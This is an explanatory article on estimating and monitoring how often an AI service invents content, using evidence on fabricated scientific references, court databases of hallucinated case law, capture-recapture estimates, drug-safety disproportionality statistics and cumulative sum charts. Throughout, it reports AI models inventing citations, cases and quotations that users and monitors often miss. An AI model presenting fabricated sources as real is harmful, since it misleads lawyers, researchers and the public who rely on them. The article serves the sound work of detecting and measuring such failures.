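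The best evidence on how many AI fabrications professionals miss comes from scientific references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Some references had failed to match any known paper even before chatbots were common, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, that increase had reached 0.21% to 1.91% of references, depending on the collection. The researchers estimated that the four collections would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

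Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation at arXiv, a large site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. They also followed 2,241 biology papers from a similar site, bioRxiv, into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Moderators at arXiv don't set out to check reference lists, so the first figure measures how often fabrications get through when nobody is looking for them in particular, as is the case with most chatbot users.

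Moderators were more likely to stop invented references when the paper had other faults. The rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But most of the growth was in papers where at most a tenth of the references were untraceable, and readers have less reason to suspect those papers.

Counting only confirmed cases can greatly understate the number of fabrications. The audit by Topaz and colleagues described earlier confirmed 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated about 8,100 in one month in PubMed Central, a large collection of biomedical papers. The two studies cover different periods, and part of the increase that Zhao and colleagues measured could have other causes, but a gap this large suggests that the confirmed cases were a small part of the total.

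### Publicity and new products

News coverage can multiply reports of a problem that has hardly changed. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but not the drug itself. Kate Faasse and colleagues wrote in the *BMJ* in 2009 that the country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the medicine in the 30 years before the change. It received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, as newspapers and television covered patients' complaints.

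The same thing could happen to the hypothetical service. If a newspaper ran a story about its invented court cases, lawyers would start checking citations, and reports of invented cases would rise even if the model invented no more of them than before. Reports about medicines might not rise, so the operator could wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at law.

Public collections of AI failures depend on publicity. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who said that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because many of these collections draw on press reports. Rao and colleagues also cite a finding that each incident database uses its own criteria, so two databases can show different trends for the same year.

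Newness may have a similar effect, though the evidence from medicine is disputed. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber showed that British reports about several anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of the second year on the market and then fell, although doctors went on prescribing them. Drug-safety specialists call this the *Weber effect*. In 2014 Keith Hoffman and colleagues studied 62 drugs approved in the US between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow this pattern.

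An operator shouldn't assume that reports will peak after a launch, or correct for a peak it hasn't observed. But a fall in reports doesn't prove that the model has improved. People often look for mistakes when they try a new model, and they may stop reporting them once the novelty wears off. Random audits from before and after the fall would help show whether the model now makes fewer mistakes.

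### What the court databases count

Courts provide the best public record of AI fabrications. A legal citation points to a document that other people can look up, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The opposing side gains by finding a false citation, and a judge who discovers one may describe it in a published decision. When a model invents a restaurant recommendation, there is no opposing side looking for the error and no public record of it.

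Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts his total at 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, but that total includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

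Even for the same country, the totals depend on who is counting. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three counts of American decisions from early June 2026. Lexis and Westlaw, both commercial legal databases, put a warning on decisions containing suspect citations.

| Source | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
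| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Charlotin has only about 12% more federal cases than Westlaw but more than twice as many state cases. Much of the disagreement is therefore about state courts, where the three sources may differ in which decisions they collect and how they label them. A count can also fail for a trivial reason. The librarian who made the comparison had set up an alert for new Westlaw cases, but it stopped working when Westlaw reworded its warning.

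The three totals overlap, so adding them would count many cases two or three times. Duplicates are an old problem in drug safety, where a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction. In law, one invented case can also appear in several decisions. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) attached a copy of an invented judgment to his ruling, and in 2026 an appeal court cited the same judgment as a warning. A search for decisions that mention this judgment would find both, although a chatbot invented it only once. Counting decisions can also undercount fabrications, since the lawyers in *Mata* had cited six invented cases.

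The operator of the invented service can remove most duplicates by giving each answer an identifier and attaching it to every report about that answer. The operator should also keep the number of reports, because 50 people complaining about one widely shared answer may indicate how many people it reached.

None of these lists has a denominator. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered", and that hallucinations were not a major problem. His database can't establish this, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many fabrications nobody caught. Charlotin notes that there must be more fake citations than he has listed. UNC Law Library also points out that the public sees a case only if someone got caught and a court reported it. The brief in the Georgia murder case, for example, got past the trial judge.

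The recent trend is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth by November 23, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. Hicks cites a survey that offers indirect support, in which 96% of summer trainees at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If more lawyers use AI and courts find fewer fabrications, the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen.

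A fall in Charlotin's count of court decisions involving AI fabrications may mean that the models have improved, but the count could also fall without any improvement. Judges may have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them, and lawyers may be removing more fabrications before they file. Fabrications may also have become subtler and harder for courts to catch, with more misdescribed rulings and fewer nonexistent cases. The latest figures will also probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

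Drug regulators don't know how many doses were taken, so they compare reports with other reports, which partly makes up for the missing number. An AI operator knows how many answers its model gave, so it can divide reports by answers. For the hypothetical service, 600 confirmed reports in 10 million answers gives a report rate of 0.006%, which is one-fiftieth of the fabrication rate.

### Incidents that set off no alarm

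Automatic monitoring may not catch what users miss. In a study from August 2026, Bajaj collected 36 public incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The study also contains 14 synthetic incidents based on patterns of failure inside companies, which the 53% excludes.

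The figure is a weak guide to fabrication. Bajaj chose incidents with documented harm, so minor failures are scarce. The collection also includes systems that generate no text, such as the Horizon accounting software that led the British Post Office to prosecute innocent branch managers. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the monitoring or evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent. The category closest to fabrication covers safety and legal compliance, including invented citations, and 8 of its 13 incidents were silent.

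Bajaj also decided alone which incidents were silent. A second expert labelled the type of failure in 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj every time, but did not judge whether an alert had gone off.

Even a larger and more careful study of public incidents would leave out failures that nobody discovered, so the 53% doesn't measure the share of all failures that stay hidden. But in these 19 cases the automatic alerts failed and people found the problem, which suggests that operators with such alerts still benefit from complaints and manual reviews.

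### What reports do well

A single report, even an atypical one, can reveal a kind of fabrication the operator had not thought of. Court decisions have helped legal publishers distinguish several kinds. A Lexis representative listed invented citations, invented case names attached to real citations, invented quotations from real cases, and invented rulings attributed to real cases. Looking up the cases in a register would miss the last two.

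Reports also supply difficult test cases. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a similar test from two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the user-flagged errors significantly less often, which suggests that many of Sol's errors were new.

The test is efficient because it concentrates on conversations where fabrication is likely. For the invented service, 1,000 flagged conversations might contain hundreds of fabrications, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size. Because the test selects conversations this way, its error rate does not measure the rate in ordinary traffic.

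A test built from conversations that users flagged can also favour newer models. Suppose an old and a new model fabricate equally often but on different questions. Users have flagged only the old model's failures, so the test covers few of the new model's weak spots and will make it look better. To reduce this bias, the operator could add conversations that users of the new model have flagged. The test would still leave out fabrications that users of both models believed, so it should also include some that experts found in random audits.

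### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both have missed. Ecologists use this idea, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

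Suppose the operator of the invented service has 600 confirmed reports from users. Its experts also check the grader's flags, drawn at random, until they have confirmed 1,000 fabrications. Of these, 20 are on both lists. The grader's list therefore contains 20 of the 600 reported fabrications, or one in 30. If it contains the same share of all fabrications, the total is 30 times 1,000:

total = reports × grader finds / number on both lists = 600 × 1,000 / 20 = 30,000

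This is the true number, although the two lists together contain only 1,580 fabrications. But the estimate depends heavily on the small overlap between the lists. Chance could plausibly have made that overlap anything from 12 to 31, so the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 49,000. The estimate would also rise to 40,000 if the operator failed to recognise five of the 20 matches, perhaps because users had sent screenshots. Both lists must also cover the same month and traffic.

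The most serious problem is that some fabrications are easier for everyone to catch. Suppose the experts start with the flags the grader scored as most suspicious, instead of drawing flags at random. They again confirm 1,000 fabrications, but more of them are obvious ones that users also reported. The overlap rises to 60, and the estimate falls to 600 × 1,000 / 60 = 10,000, a third of the true number.

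The earlier split between obvious and plausible fabrications shows how this happens.

| | True number | Reported | Found with the grader | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 3,000 | 330 | 500 | 55 | 3,000 |
| Plausible | 27,000 | 270 | 500 | 5 | 27,000 |
| All together | 30,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 60 | 10,000 |

Within each group, being on one list makes a fabrication no more likely to be on the other, so the separate estimates are correct. Combining the groups makes the overlap misleadingly large, and almost all of that overlap comes from the obvious fabrications. The operator could avoid this error by having experts grade how obvious each confirmed fabrication is, then making a separate estimate for each grade. But the estimate for plausible fabrications would then depend on just five that appear on both lists, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about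 12,000 to 83,000.

The estimate can also be too high. If the grader were good at checking citations while users mostly reported wrong prices, the lists would hardly overlap. With five matches, the estimate would be 120,000.

Drawing the flags at random limits the error. The grader in the earlier example flags 24,000 of the 30,000 fabrications. Even if it flagged every fabrication that users reported, a random 1,000 of its true flags would include about 25 of those reported fabrications on average, and the estimate would be 24,000. That estimate would omit the 6,000 fabrications that the grader can't detect, but it would be much closer to the true total than an estimate of 10,000.

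Capture-recapture takes about as much expert time as an audit. Only 19% of the grader's flags are correct, so experts would have to check about 5,200 of them to confirm 1,000 fabrications, which would take about 860 hours at ten minutes each. An audit that samples both flagged and unflagged answers takes about 840 hours and gives a margin of 20%, without assuming anything about who reports what. Capture-recapture makes more sense for an operator that already has both lists and wants a rough check on them.

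The overlap can also help the operator interpret changes in the number of complaints. If users had reported 20 of the 1,000 fabrications found through the grader, they are reporting about 2% of the kind the grader can find. If complaints double the next month and users have reported 40 of the next 1,000 fabrications found the same way, users are probably reporting a larger share, perhaps because of a news story or a new button. If the overlap is still about 20, the model may be fabricating more often, and the operator should investigate.

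## Finding clusters in reports with drug-safety statistics

Drug regulators compare reports with other reports because they don't know how many people took each drug. In VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of about 40 million reports of suspected side effects, researchers can work out what share of a drug's reports mention a rash and compare it with the share for all other drugs. This comparison, called *disproportionality analysis*, could also help an operator find out whether one kind of fabrication makes up an unusual share of the reports about one model version.

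### Four measures from one table

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical service has confirmed 4,000 reports of fabrications over seven months. Of these, 400 concern answers from model version B, and 40 of those 400 describe invented case law. The other 3,600 reports concern other versions, and 60 of them describe invented case law.

| | Invented case law | Other fabrications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
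| Version B | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| All other versions | c = 60 | d = 3,540 | 3,600 |
| Total | 100 | 3,900 | 4,000 |

The operator can compare the shares without knowing how many answers each version gave. If twice as many people used version B, it would get about 800 reports, about 80 of them of invented case law, and the share would still be 10%. The share would also stay the same if version B's users became twice as likely to report every kind of fabrication, but it would change if they became more likely to report only one kind.

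The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides version B's share by the share for the other versions:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (40 / 400) / (60 / 3,600) = 6.0

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. Version B has one report of invented case law for every 9 other reports, and the other versions have one for every 59:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 360) / (60 / 3,540) = 6.6

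Two further measures start from an expected count. Invented case law accounts for 100 of the 4,000 reports, or 2.5%, so a typical version with 400 reports would have 10 about invented case law. Version B has 40, four times as many. (The PRR is higher than 4 because it leaves version B out of the comparison group.)

The *information component* (IC) puts this ratio on a scale where each extra point means a doubling. The formula in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* adds 0.5 to both counts:

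IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(40.5 / 10.5) = 1.95

The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) needs data from the whole database. A statistical model first estimates how widely the ratio of observed to expected reports varies across all drugs and reactions. It then combines that pattern with the counts for one drug and one reaction, which gives a distribution of plausible values for the underlying ratio, λ (lambda). The EBGM is the geometric mean of that distribution:

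EBGM = exp(average of ln λ)

The operator can't calculate it from a single table, but for version B it would probably be slightly below 4.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the thresholds that drug-safety researchers usually apply.

| Measure | Version B | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
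| PRR | 6.0 (95% interval 4.1 to 8.8) | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 6.6 (95% interval 4.3 to 9.9) | Lower limit above 1 and at least 3 reports |
| IC | 1.95 (lower limit 1.42) | Lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM | Probably just under 4 | Lower limit of the 90% interval at least 2 |

Chi-square measures how far the table is from what chance would produce, and for version B it is about 99. Some researchers use a looser rule that requires only a lower limit above 1 for the PRR and at least three reports.

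Version B easily passes the first three thresholds, so chance is a poor explanation for its 40 reports. But a PRR of 6.0 does not mean that version B invents case law six times as often as the others. Cutroneo and colleagues say that studies found only a moderate to weak correlation between these measures and actual risks from clinical and population research. They call a result above the threshold a "signal of disproportionate reporting", and want experts to read the individual reports before anyone treats it as a signal about the drug itself.

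Chance becomes a problem when an operator tests many combinations. If the invented service has 20 model versions and 50 kinds of fabrication, there are 1,000 combinations. Even if the versions were identical, about 25 combinations (2.5%) could have a lower limit above 1 by chance. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not adequately address this problem.

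### Why small counts need shrinking

Suppose only one of the 4,000 reports describes an invented bus route, and it concerns version B. The expected count is 0.1, so the ratio of observed to expected reports is 10. Ranking by this ratio would put that single report above 40 reports of invented case law.

The ROR works even worse in this case because no other version has a report of an invented bus route, so the formula divides by zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to every cell of the table, which gives an ROR of 27. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that this correction can artificially inflate an association.

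The IC and the EBGM reduce the problem by *shrinkage*, which pulls each ratio towards 1, the value for no association. The pull is strong when the counts are small and weak when they are large. With 0.5 added to the observed and expected counts, the ratio for the bus route falls from 10 to 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5, while the ratio for case law barely changes, from 4 to 3.9. The lower limit of the IC settles the matter:

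lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For the bus route this is about −2.5, well below the threshold of 0. For case law it is 1.42.

Shrinkage can delay the detection of a real problem that has produced only one or two reports. An invented drug dose could justify an investigation after a single report, whatever its IC.

### Other ways to get the same numbers

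Version B could have the same table without being worse than the others. Suppose it starts with 366 reports, 6 of them about invented case law, which is nearly the same share as for the other versions. After a newspaper story about version B's fake court cases, lawyers check their old citations and report 34 more. Now 40 of version B's 400 reports are about invented case law, and its PRR is 6.0.

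Confirming the reports would not reveal this mistake, because all 34 fabrications really occurred, but comparing the dates of the reports and the answers might. If most of the reports arrived in the two weeks after the story and concerned answers that were months old, publicity would be the likely cause.

Publicity has distorted these statistics before. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) uses VigiBase to show the effect of a fraudulent paper, since retracted, that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Up to 1998 the database had one report of autism after the vaccine. In 1999 it had 42, when 0.4 were expected. Reports of autism also became disproportionate for other vaccines.

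Differences between the versions' users can produce the same table without a news story. Suppose lawyers send 200 of the 400 reports about version B but only 300 of the 3,600 about other versions.

| Reports from lawyers | Invented case law | All fabrications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| All other versions | 60 | 300 | 20% |

If only lawyers report invented case law, the overall PRR is still 6.0, but the PRR among lawyers is 1.0. The overall PRR is higher because lawyers make up a larger share of the people who report version B's mistakes.

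Fusaroli and colleagues found a similar pattern with insulin and strokes. VigiBase had 167 reports of stroke with insulin, compared with 114 expected. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment included 81 strokes, compared with 166 expected.

Splitting reports into groups can also introduce errors. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, can damage the heart, and VigiBase had 359 reports of heart failure with it, against 152 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only reports marked as serious, there were 261, fewer than the 291 expected. Cancer patients are frail, so even their reports of minor reactions are often marked as serious. The restriction therefore removed a smaller share of pembrolizumab's other reports than of other drugs' reports, and heart failure no longer stood out. An operator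 that kept only grade 3 fabrications could make the same mistake with a model version used in hospitals, because reviewers might give almost any fabrication there a high grade.

Finally, the reports may not be independent. VigiBase had 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, compared with an expected 101. But 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain. Fusaroli and colleagues think most of them probably came from a single lawsuit. When reports listing all seven were excluded, there were 67 cases, compared with an expected 97. The invented service could have the same problem if one law firm sent a large batch of complaints, so the operator should also calculate the PRR without reports from the most frequent reporters.

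### How one problem can hide another

Many reports about one problem can hide a second problem, which is called *masking*. Suppose version B also has 12 reports of invented drug doses among its 400 (3%), while the other versions have 36 among 3,600 (1%). The PRR is 3.0, with a lower limit of 1.6, so the operator investigates.

Suppose the newspaper story brings in 800 more reports of invented case law from version B. The 12 reports of invented doses are now among 1,200, or 1%, so the PRR falls to 1.0 and the operator loses the signal, although the doses are as dangerous as before. The operator can recover the signal by removing all reports of invented case law, from every version, and recalculating. Version B then has 12 reports of invented doses among 360, the others have 36 among 3,540, and the PRR is 3.3.

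Another product can also cause masking. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can cause rhabdomyolysis, a serious breakdown of muscle, and 43% of all rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase involve them. These reports raise the expected count for every other drug. Fusaroli and colleagues examined venlafaxine, an antidepressant that is also disproportionately reported with rhabdomyolysis. By 2003 it had 15 such reports, fewer than the 23 expected. When they removed the statin cases, it had 14 reports, with 6 expected. With the statin cases included, the association did not show up until 2010.

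Severe masking seems to be rare in large databases. *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect of disproportionality analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) examined almost 50,000 combinations of drugs and reactions in EudraVigilance, the EU's database, and in one kept by Pfizer. Some masking affected about 60% of the combinations in EudraVigilance and 84% in Pfizer's database, but important masking affected only 0.003%, mostly for reactions that people rarely report. Removing the product with the strongest masking effect still revealed 974 further signals of disproportionate reporting in EudraVigilance, including some real ones. Many of these were probably close to the threshold already.

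A flood of reports can strengthen some signals and weaken others. Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023), in *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, recalculated the ROR for 52 signals after removing COVID-19 vaccine reports from EudraVigilance. The vaccine reports had hidden five of the signals. Removing them raised the lower limit for heavy menstrual bleeding with caplacizumab, a drug for a rare clotting disorder, from 0.98 to 3.47. However, the vaccine reports had raised the lower limit for 35 of the 52 signals, and one of these passed the threshold only because of them. If a flood of reports rarely mentions a particular reaction, that reaction makes up a smaller share of the database, so other drugs with reports of it stand out more.

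An operator can check for masking with *negative controls*, which are combinations where it has no reason to expect a problem. Their ratios should average close to 1. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis, a FAERS pharmacovigilance study* used 34 such controls to study drugs that can cause bone tissue to die. The controls' median ROR was only 0.16, because a few groups of drugs dominated the reports. Removing about 572,000 reports that named those drugs raised the median to 0.44, which suggests that much of the masking remained.

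### How well the measures find real drug reactions

These methods may perform worse in routine use than in tests, because researchers often test them on well-known reactions, which people report differently from newly emerging ones, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*.

Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, designed a fairer test. They collected 62 drug-reaction pairs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had added to drug labels in 2013. For comparison, they randomly matched the same drugs and reactions to make 75 pairs that were not on the labels. They then calculated each pair's EBGM from the FDA's database of more than 6 million reports, using only the reports available at various earlier dates.

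| Reports up to | AUROC |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 0.70 |
| End of 2009 | 0.72 |
| End of 2011 | 0.77 |
| Third quarter of 2013 | 0.81 |

The AUROC measures how well the EBGM ranks real reactions above false ones. About five years before the label changes, the EBGM already did this somewhat better than chance. About one year before, it would have ranked a real reaction above a false one roughly three times in four. The 2013 result may overstate its performance, since some reports could have arrived after the FDA announced the new risks. The FDA may also have begun investigating up to two years before changing a label, which would make the EBGM's lead over the regulator shorter than the time between its signal and the label change.

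The usual threshold would have missed at least half of the real reactions, even with all the data. Their median EBGM was 1.65, and the lower limit cannot reach 2 if the EBGM itself is below 2. An operator that adopted this threshold unchanged might have few false alarms but would overlook many real clusters.

The EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, tested a looser threshold that flagged a combination when the lower limit of the PRR was above 1 and there were at least three reports. PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring* says that this screening could have detected about 54% of the clinically important reactions earlier than routine monitoring did. Routine monitoring was presumably at least as fast for the rest. The EMA concluded that regulators should use both screening and routine monitoring.

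The choice of threshold seems to matter more than the choice of measure. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes research by PROTECT, a European consortium, which concluded that users can choose whichever measure is easiest to calculate and explain. They should then set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of signals their staff can investigate. Hammad and colleagues cite a comparison across several databases in which no method consistently performed best and precision fell as drugs spent longer on the market.

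Tests that keep each measure's usual threshold can give a different impression. In *Post-marketing surveillance study on influenza vaccine in South Korea*, the IC had the highest specificity of three methods, 94.7%, while the PRR did worst on every other metric. But the study covered only one type of vaccine, and a stricter threshold can raise specificity without improving the underlying measure.

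Hammad and colleagues, who all work for the drug company Takeda, describe two false alarms. Early analyses linked statins to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, but an FDA investigation and later population studies found no increased risk. Other analyses linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. That signal disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with other treatments for the same patients, and later studies suggested that the drugs may protect the kidneys. A drug company has an interest in emphasising false alarms, but both examples are based on research by others.

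The measures can also miss a problem that a few good reports reveal. In VigiBase, the asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of abnormal sensitivity to light, fewer than the 37 expected. Yet the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the database, identified a signal in 2009 from only 16 cases. Fusaroli and colleagues explain that the cases came from eight countries, and that montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. In four cases the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient resumed.

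### The case for "algorithmovigilance"

Peter Embi, who works on the use of data in medicine, proposed the word *algorithmovigilance* in 2021 for monitoring medical algorithms after their release. Balendran and colleagues developed the idea by suggesting AI equivalents for what drug regulators do. They point out that regulators already monitor some widely used drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

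Balendran and colleagues want developers to update their safety findings periodically, as drug companies must, using data from different hospitals and periods. They also propose a shared vocabulary for describing AI systems and their data, so that reports of the same problem from different hospitals can be matched. Each system would come with a table of its known problems, how often they occur and how serious they are, and a public database would collect these tables.

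To find the cause of an error in an AI system, investigators would adapt the stop-and-restart test that helped with montelukast. They would try to reproduce the error, then switch off or replace one component at a time to find which was responsible. This is much easier than retesting a patient, because nobody has to take a harmful drug a second time.

Balendran and colleagues write mainly about healthcare, though they think the approach would work elsewhere. They propose no disproportionality measure, such as the PRR or IC, and present no trial of their scheme. All the accuracy figures above come from drugs and vaccines, so an operator can't assume that the same thresholds will suit reports of fabrications. It could run its own version of the test by Harpaz and colleagues, mixing clusters of fabrications it has since confirmed with combinations it has checked and found normal, to see how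 early each measure would have separated the two groups.

They also list differences between AI and drugs. Few AI models have been through standardised testing, and their performance depends on the surrounding computer systems and working practices as well as on the patient. Investigators may also need identifiable patient records, which creates privacy problems.

Frequent model updates are a particular problem for disproportionality analysis. Suppose the vendor changes version B halfway through the seven months without telling the operator. Of the 200 reports about answers before the change, 3 describe invented case law, which is about the normal share, compared with 37 of the 200 about later answers. The PRR after the change is 11, but the operator sees only the combined figure of 6.0 and may blame the wrong version.

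Recording every update creates the opposite problem, because it splits the reports into smaller groups. If version B had gone through ten updates, each might have 4 reports of invented case law among 40. The share would still be 10%, but the lower limit of the IC would be −0.18 for each update, so none would pass the threshold. The operator should therefore test related updates together as well as separately.

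### Agreeing on names for problems

Reports are useful for these comparisons only if people give the same problem the same name. Drug regulators use MedDRA, a medical dictionary that arranges terms from specific to general. Chatbot users might describe one kind of fabrication as a "fake case", a "bad citation" or a "made-up precedent".

Even with a standard dictionary, choosing the right term is difficult. Fusaroli and colleagues searched for reports of "respiratory tract infection" with tisagenlecleucel, a cancer treatment that can weaken the immune system, and found 3 where 2 were expected. Doctors had filed most cases under more specific names, such as pneumonia and sinusitis. A search that included these names found 109 reports where 83 were expected.

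A broad category can also hide a cluster. Efalizumab, a treatment for psoriasis, had 23 reports in a wide category of nerve disorders, not significantly more than the 16 expected. But it had 10 reports of one specific disorder in that category, demyelinating polyneuropathy, when 2 were expected.

The operator of the hypothetical service has an advantage because its reviewers can read all 4,000 reports and apply a single case definition. As in a random audit, they should not see which version produced each answer. It would be sensible to calculate the ratios for both a broad category, such as "invented source", and a narrower one, such as "invented case law". Comparing services from different companies would be much harder unless the companies agreed on the labels first.

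### When to compare rates directly

The operator can also use its logs to calculate reports per answer for each version. Suppose version B gave 28 million of the 70 million answers over the seven months.

| | Answers | Reports of invented case law per million answers | All fabrication reports per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 28 million | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| All other versions | 42 million | 1.4 | 85.7 |

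Users reported invented case law equally often for version B and the others. The PRR is 6.0 only because version B attracted a sixth as many reports of all kinds. In general,

PRR = relative report rate for one problem / relative report rate for all problems

Version B's PRR is 1 / (1/6) = 6. If version B really fabricates less in every other respect, the operator would be wrong to withdraw it over its high PRR.

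However, version B's users may be less likely to report problems, perhaps because its report button is harder to find. If they report each fabrication a sixth as often as other users do, the equal report rates for invented case law would mean that version B invents case law six times as often. The operator should compare reports per answer when both versions use the same interface and serve similar users, and use the PRR when one version's users are less likely to report problems, by the same factor for every kind of problem.

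The operator often won't know which situation it is in, so it should compare fabrication rates directly. Its experts can draw a random sample of legal answers from each version and check the cited cases. This takes far fewer checks than an audit of all traffic, because the reports point to a topic where fabrications are likely to be concentrated. Suppose other versions invent a case in 1% of their legal answers and version B does so in 6%. The earlier formula for comparing two audits shows that an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 210 legal answers from each version. The formula is rough when one sample is expected to contain only two fabrications, so 300 from each would be safer. At ten minutes per answer, checking all 600 would take 100 hours.

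Dividing by the number of legal answers also corrects for one version receiving more legal questions than the other. The operator may still need to compare similar types of legal question, such as requests for obscure precedents. It can also rerun the reported conversations on both versions to help establish whether the version is the cause.

Disproportionality measures are still useful for screening many combinations with little effort, including ones too rare for a random audit to cover. An operator that recalculates them every week needs a sequential test, which sets stricter limits to account for repeated looks at the data. The measures are most useful to people without access to logs, such as regulators, researchers and business customers who rent a model. An outside researcher with 4,000 public reports and no traffic figures could calculate that version B's PRR is 6.0 and ask the operator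 to audit that version's legal answers.

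## Detecting a change in the rate while the system runs

An operator that repeats a random audit every week can notice when the fabrication rate changes. Suppose experts at the invented service check 2,000 random answers a week. At the usual rate of 3 in 1,000, they expect to find 6 fabrications but will sometimes find 3 or 10 by chance, so the operator needs a rule for which counts to investigate.

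### An alarm on the weekly count

The simplest rule is to sound an alarm when the experts find 12 or more fabrications in a week. If the rate has not changed, this happens about once in 50 weeks. If the rate has doubled, the alarm sounds in 54% of weeks, so the operator notices after about two weeks on average. By then users have received roughly 13,000 extra fabrications.

"Once in 50 weeks" is an average, and an operator using this rule has an even chance of getting a false alarm within 34 weeks. The figure also holds only if the operator knows the base rate exactly. If the true rate were 0.35%, which even an audit of 32,000 answers might not distinguish from 0.3%, false alarms would come about once in 19 weeks. OpenAI also found that rates vary a lot within one deployment, so real weekly counts will probably be more scattered than chance alone predicts. An operator should therefore set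 its limits from several months of its own counts.

### Cumulative sum charts

A weekly limit applies to each week's count separately, so counts of 10, 11, 8, 11 and 11 would not set off the alarm, although five such weeks in a row are very unlikely when the expected count is 6. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week.

The operator chooses the usual rate, θ₀, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, θ₁. After each answer it adds a weight W to a running score S, which never falls below zero:

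S = max(0, previous S + W)

W = ln(θ₁ / θ₀) for a fabrication

W = ln[(1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀)] for a sound answer

With θ₀ = 0.3% and θ₁ = 0.6%, each fabrication adds 0.69 to the score and each sound answer subtracts 0.003. The score stops at zero because a long run with few fabrications would otherwise push it far below zero and hide a later rise in the rate.

Over a week of 2,000 answers, the subtractions cancel out about 8.7 fabrications. The operator can therefore simplify the score by adding the number of fabrications each week and subtracting 9. Suppose it sounds the alarm when the score reaches 6.

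| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications found | 5 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The alarm sounds in week 7, though no single week had 12 fabrications. A comparison with two weekly limits shows what the operator gains.

| Rule | False alarm about once in | Average time to notice a doubling | Average time to notice a 50% rise |
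|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more in a week | 50 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 5.1 weeks |
| 14 or more in a week | 280 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 13.5 weeks |
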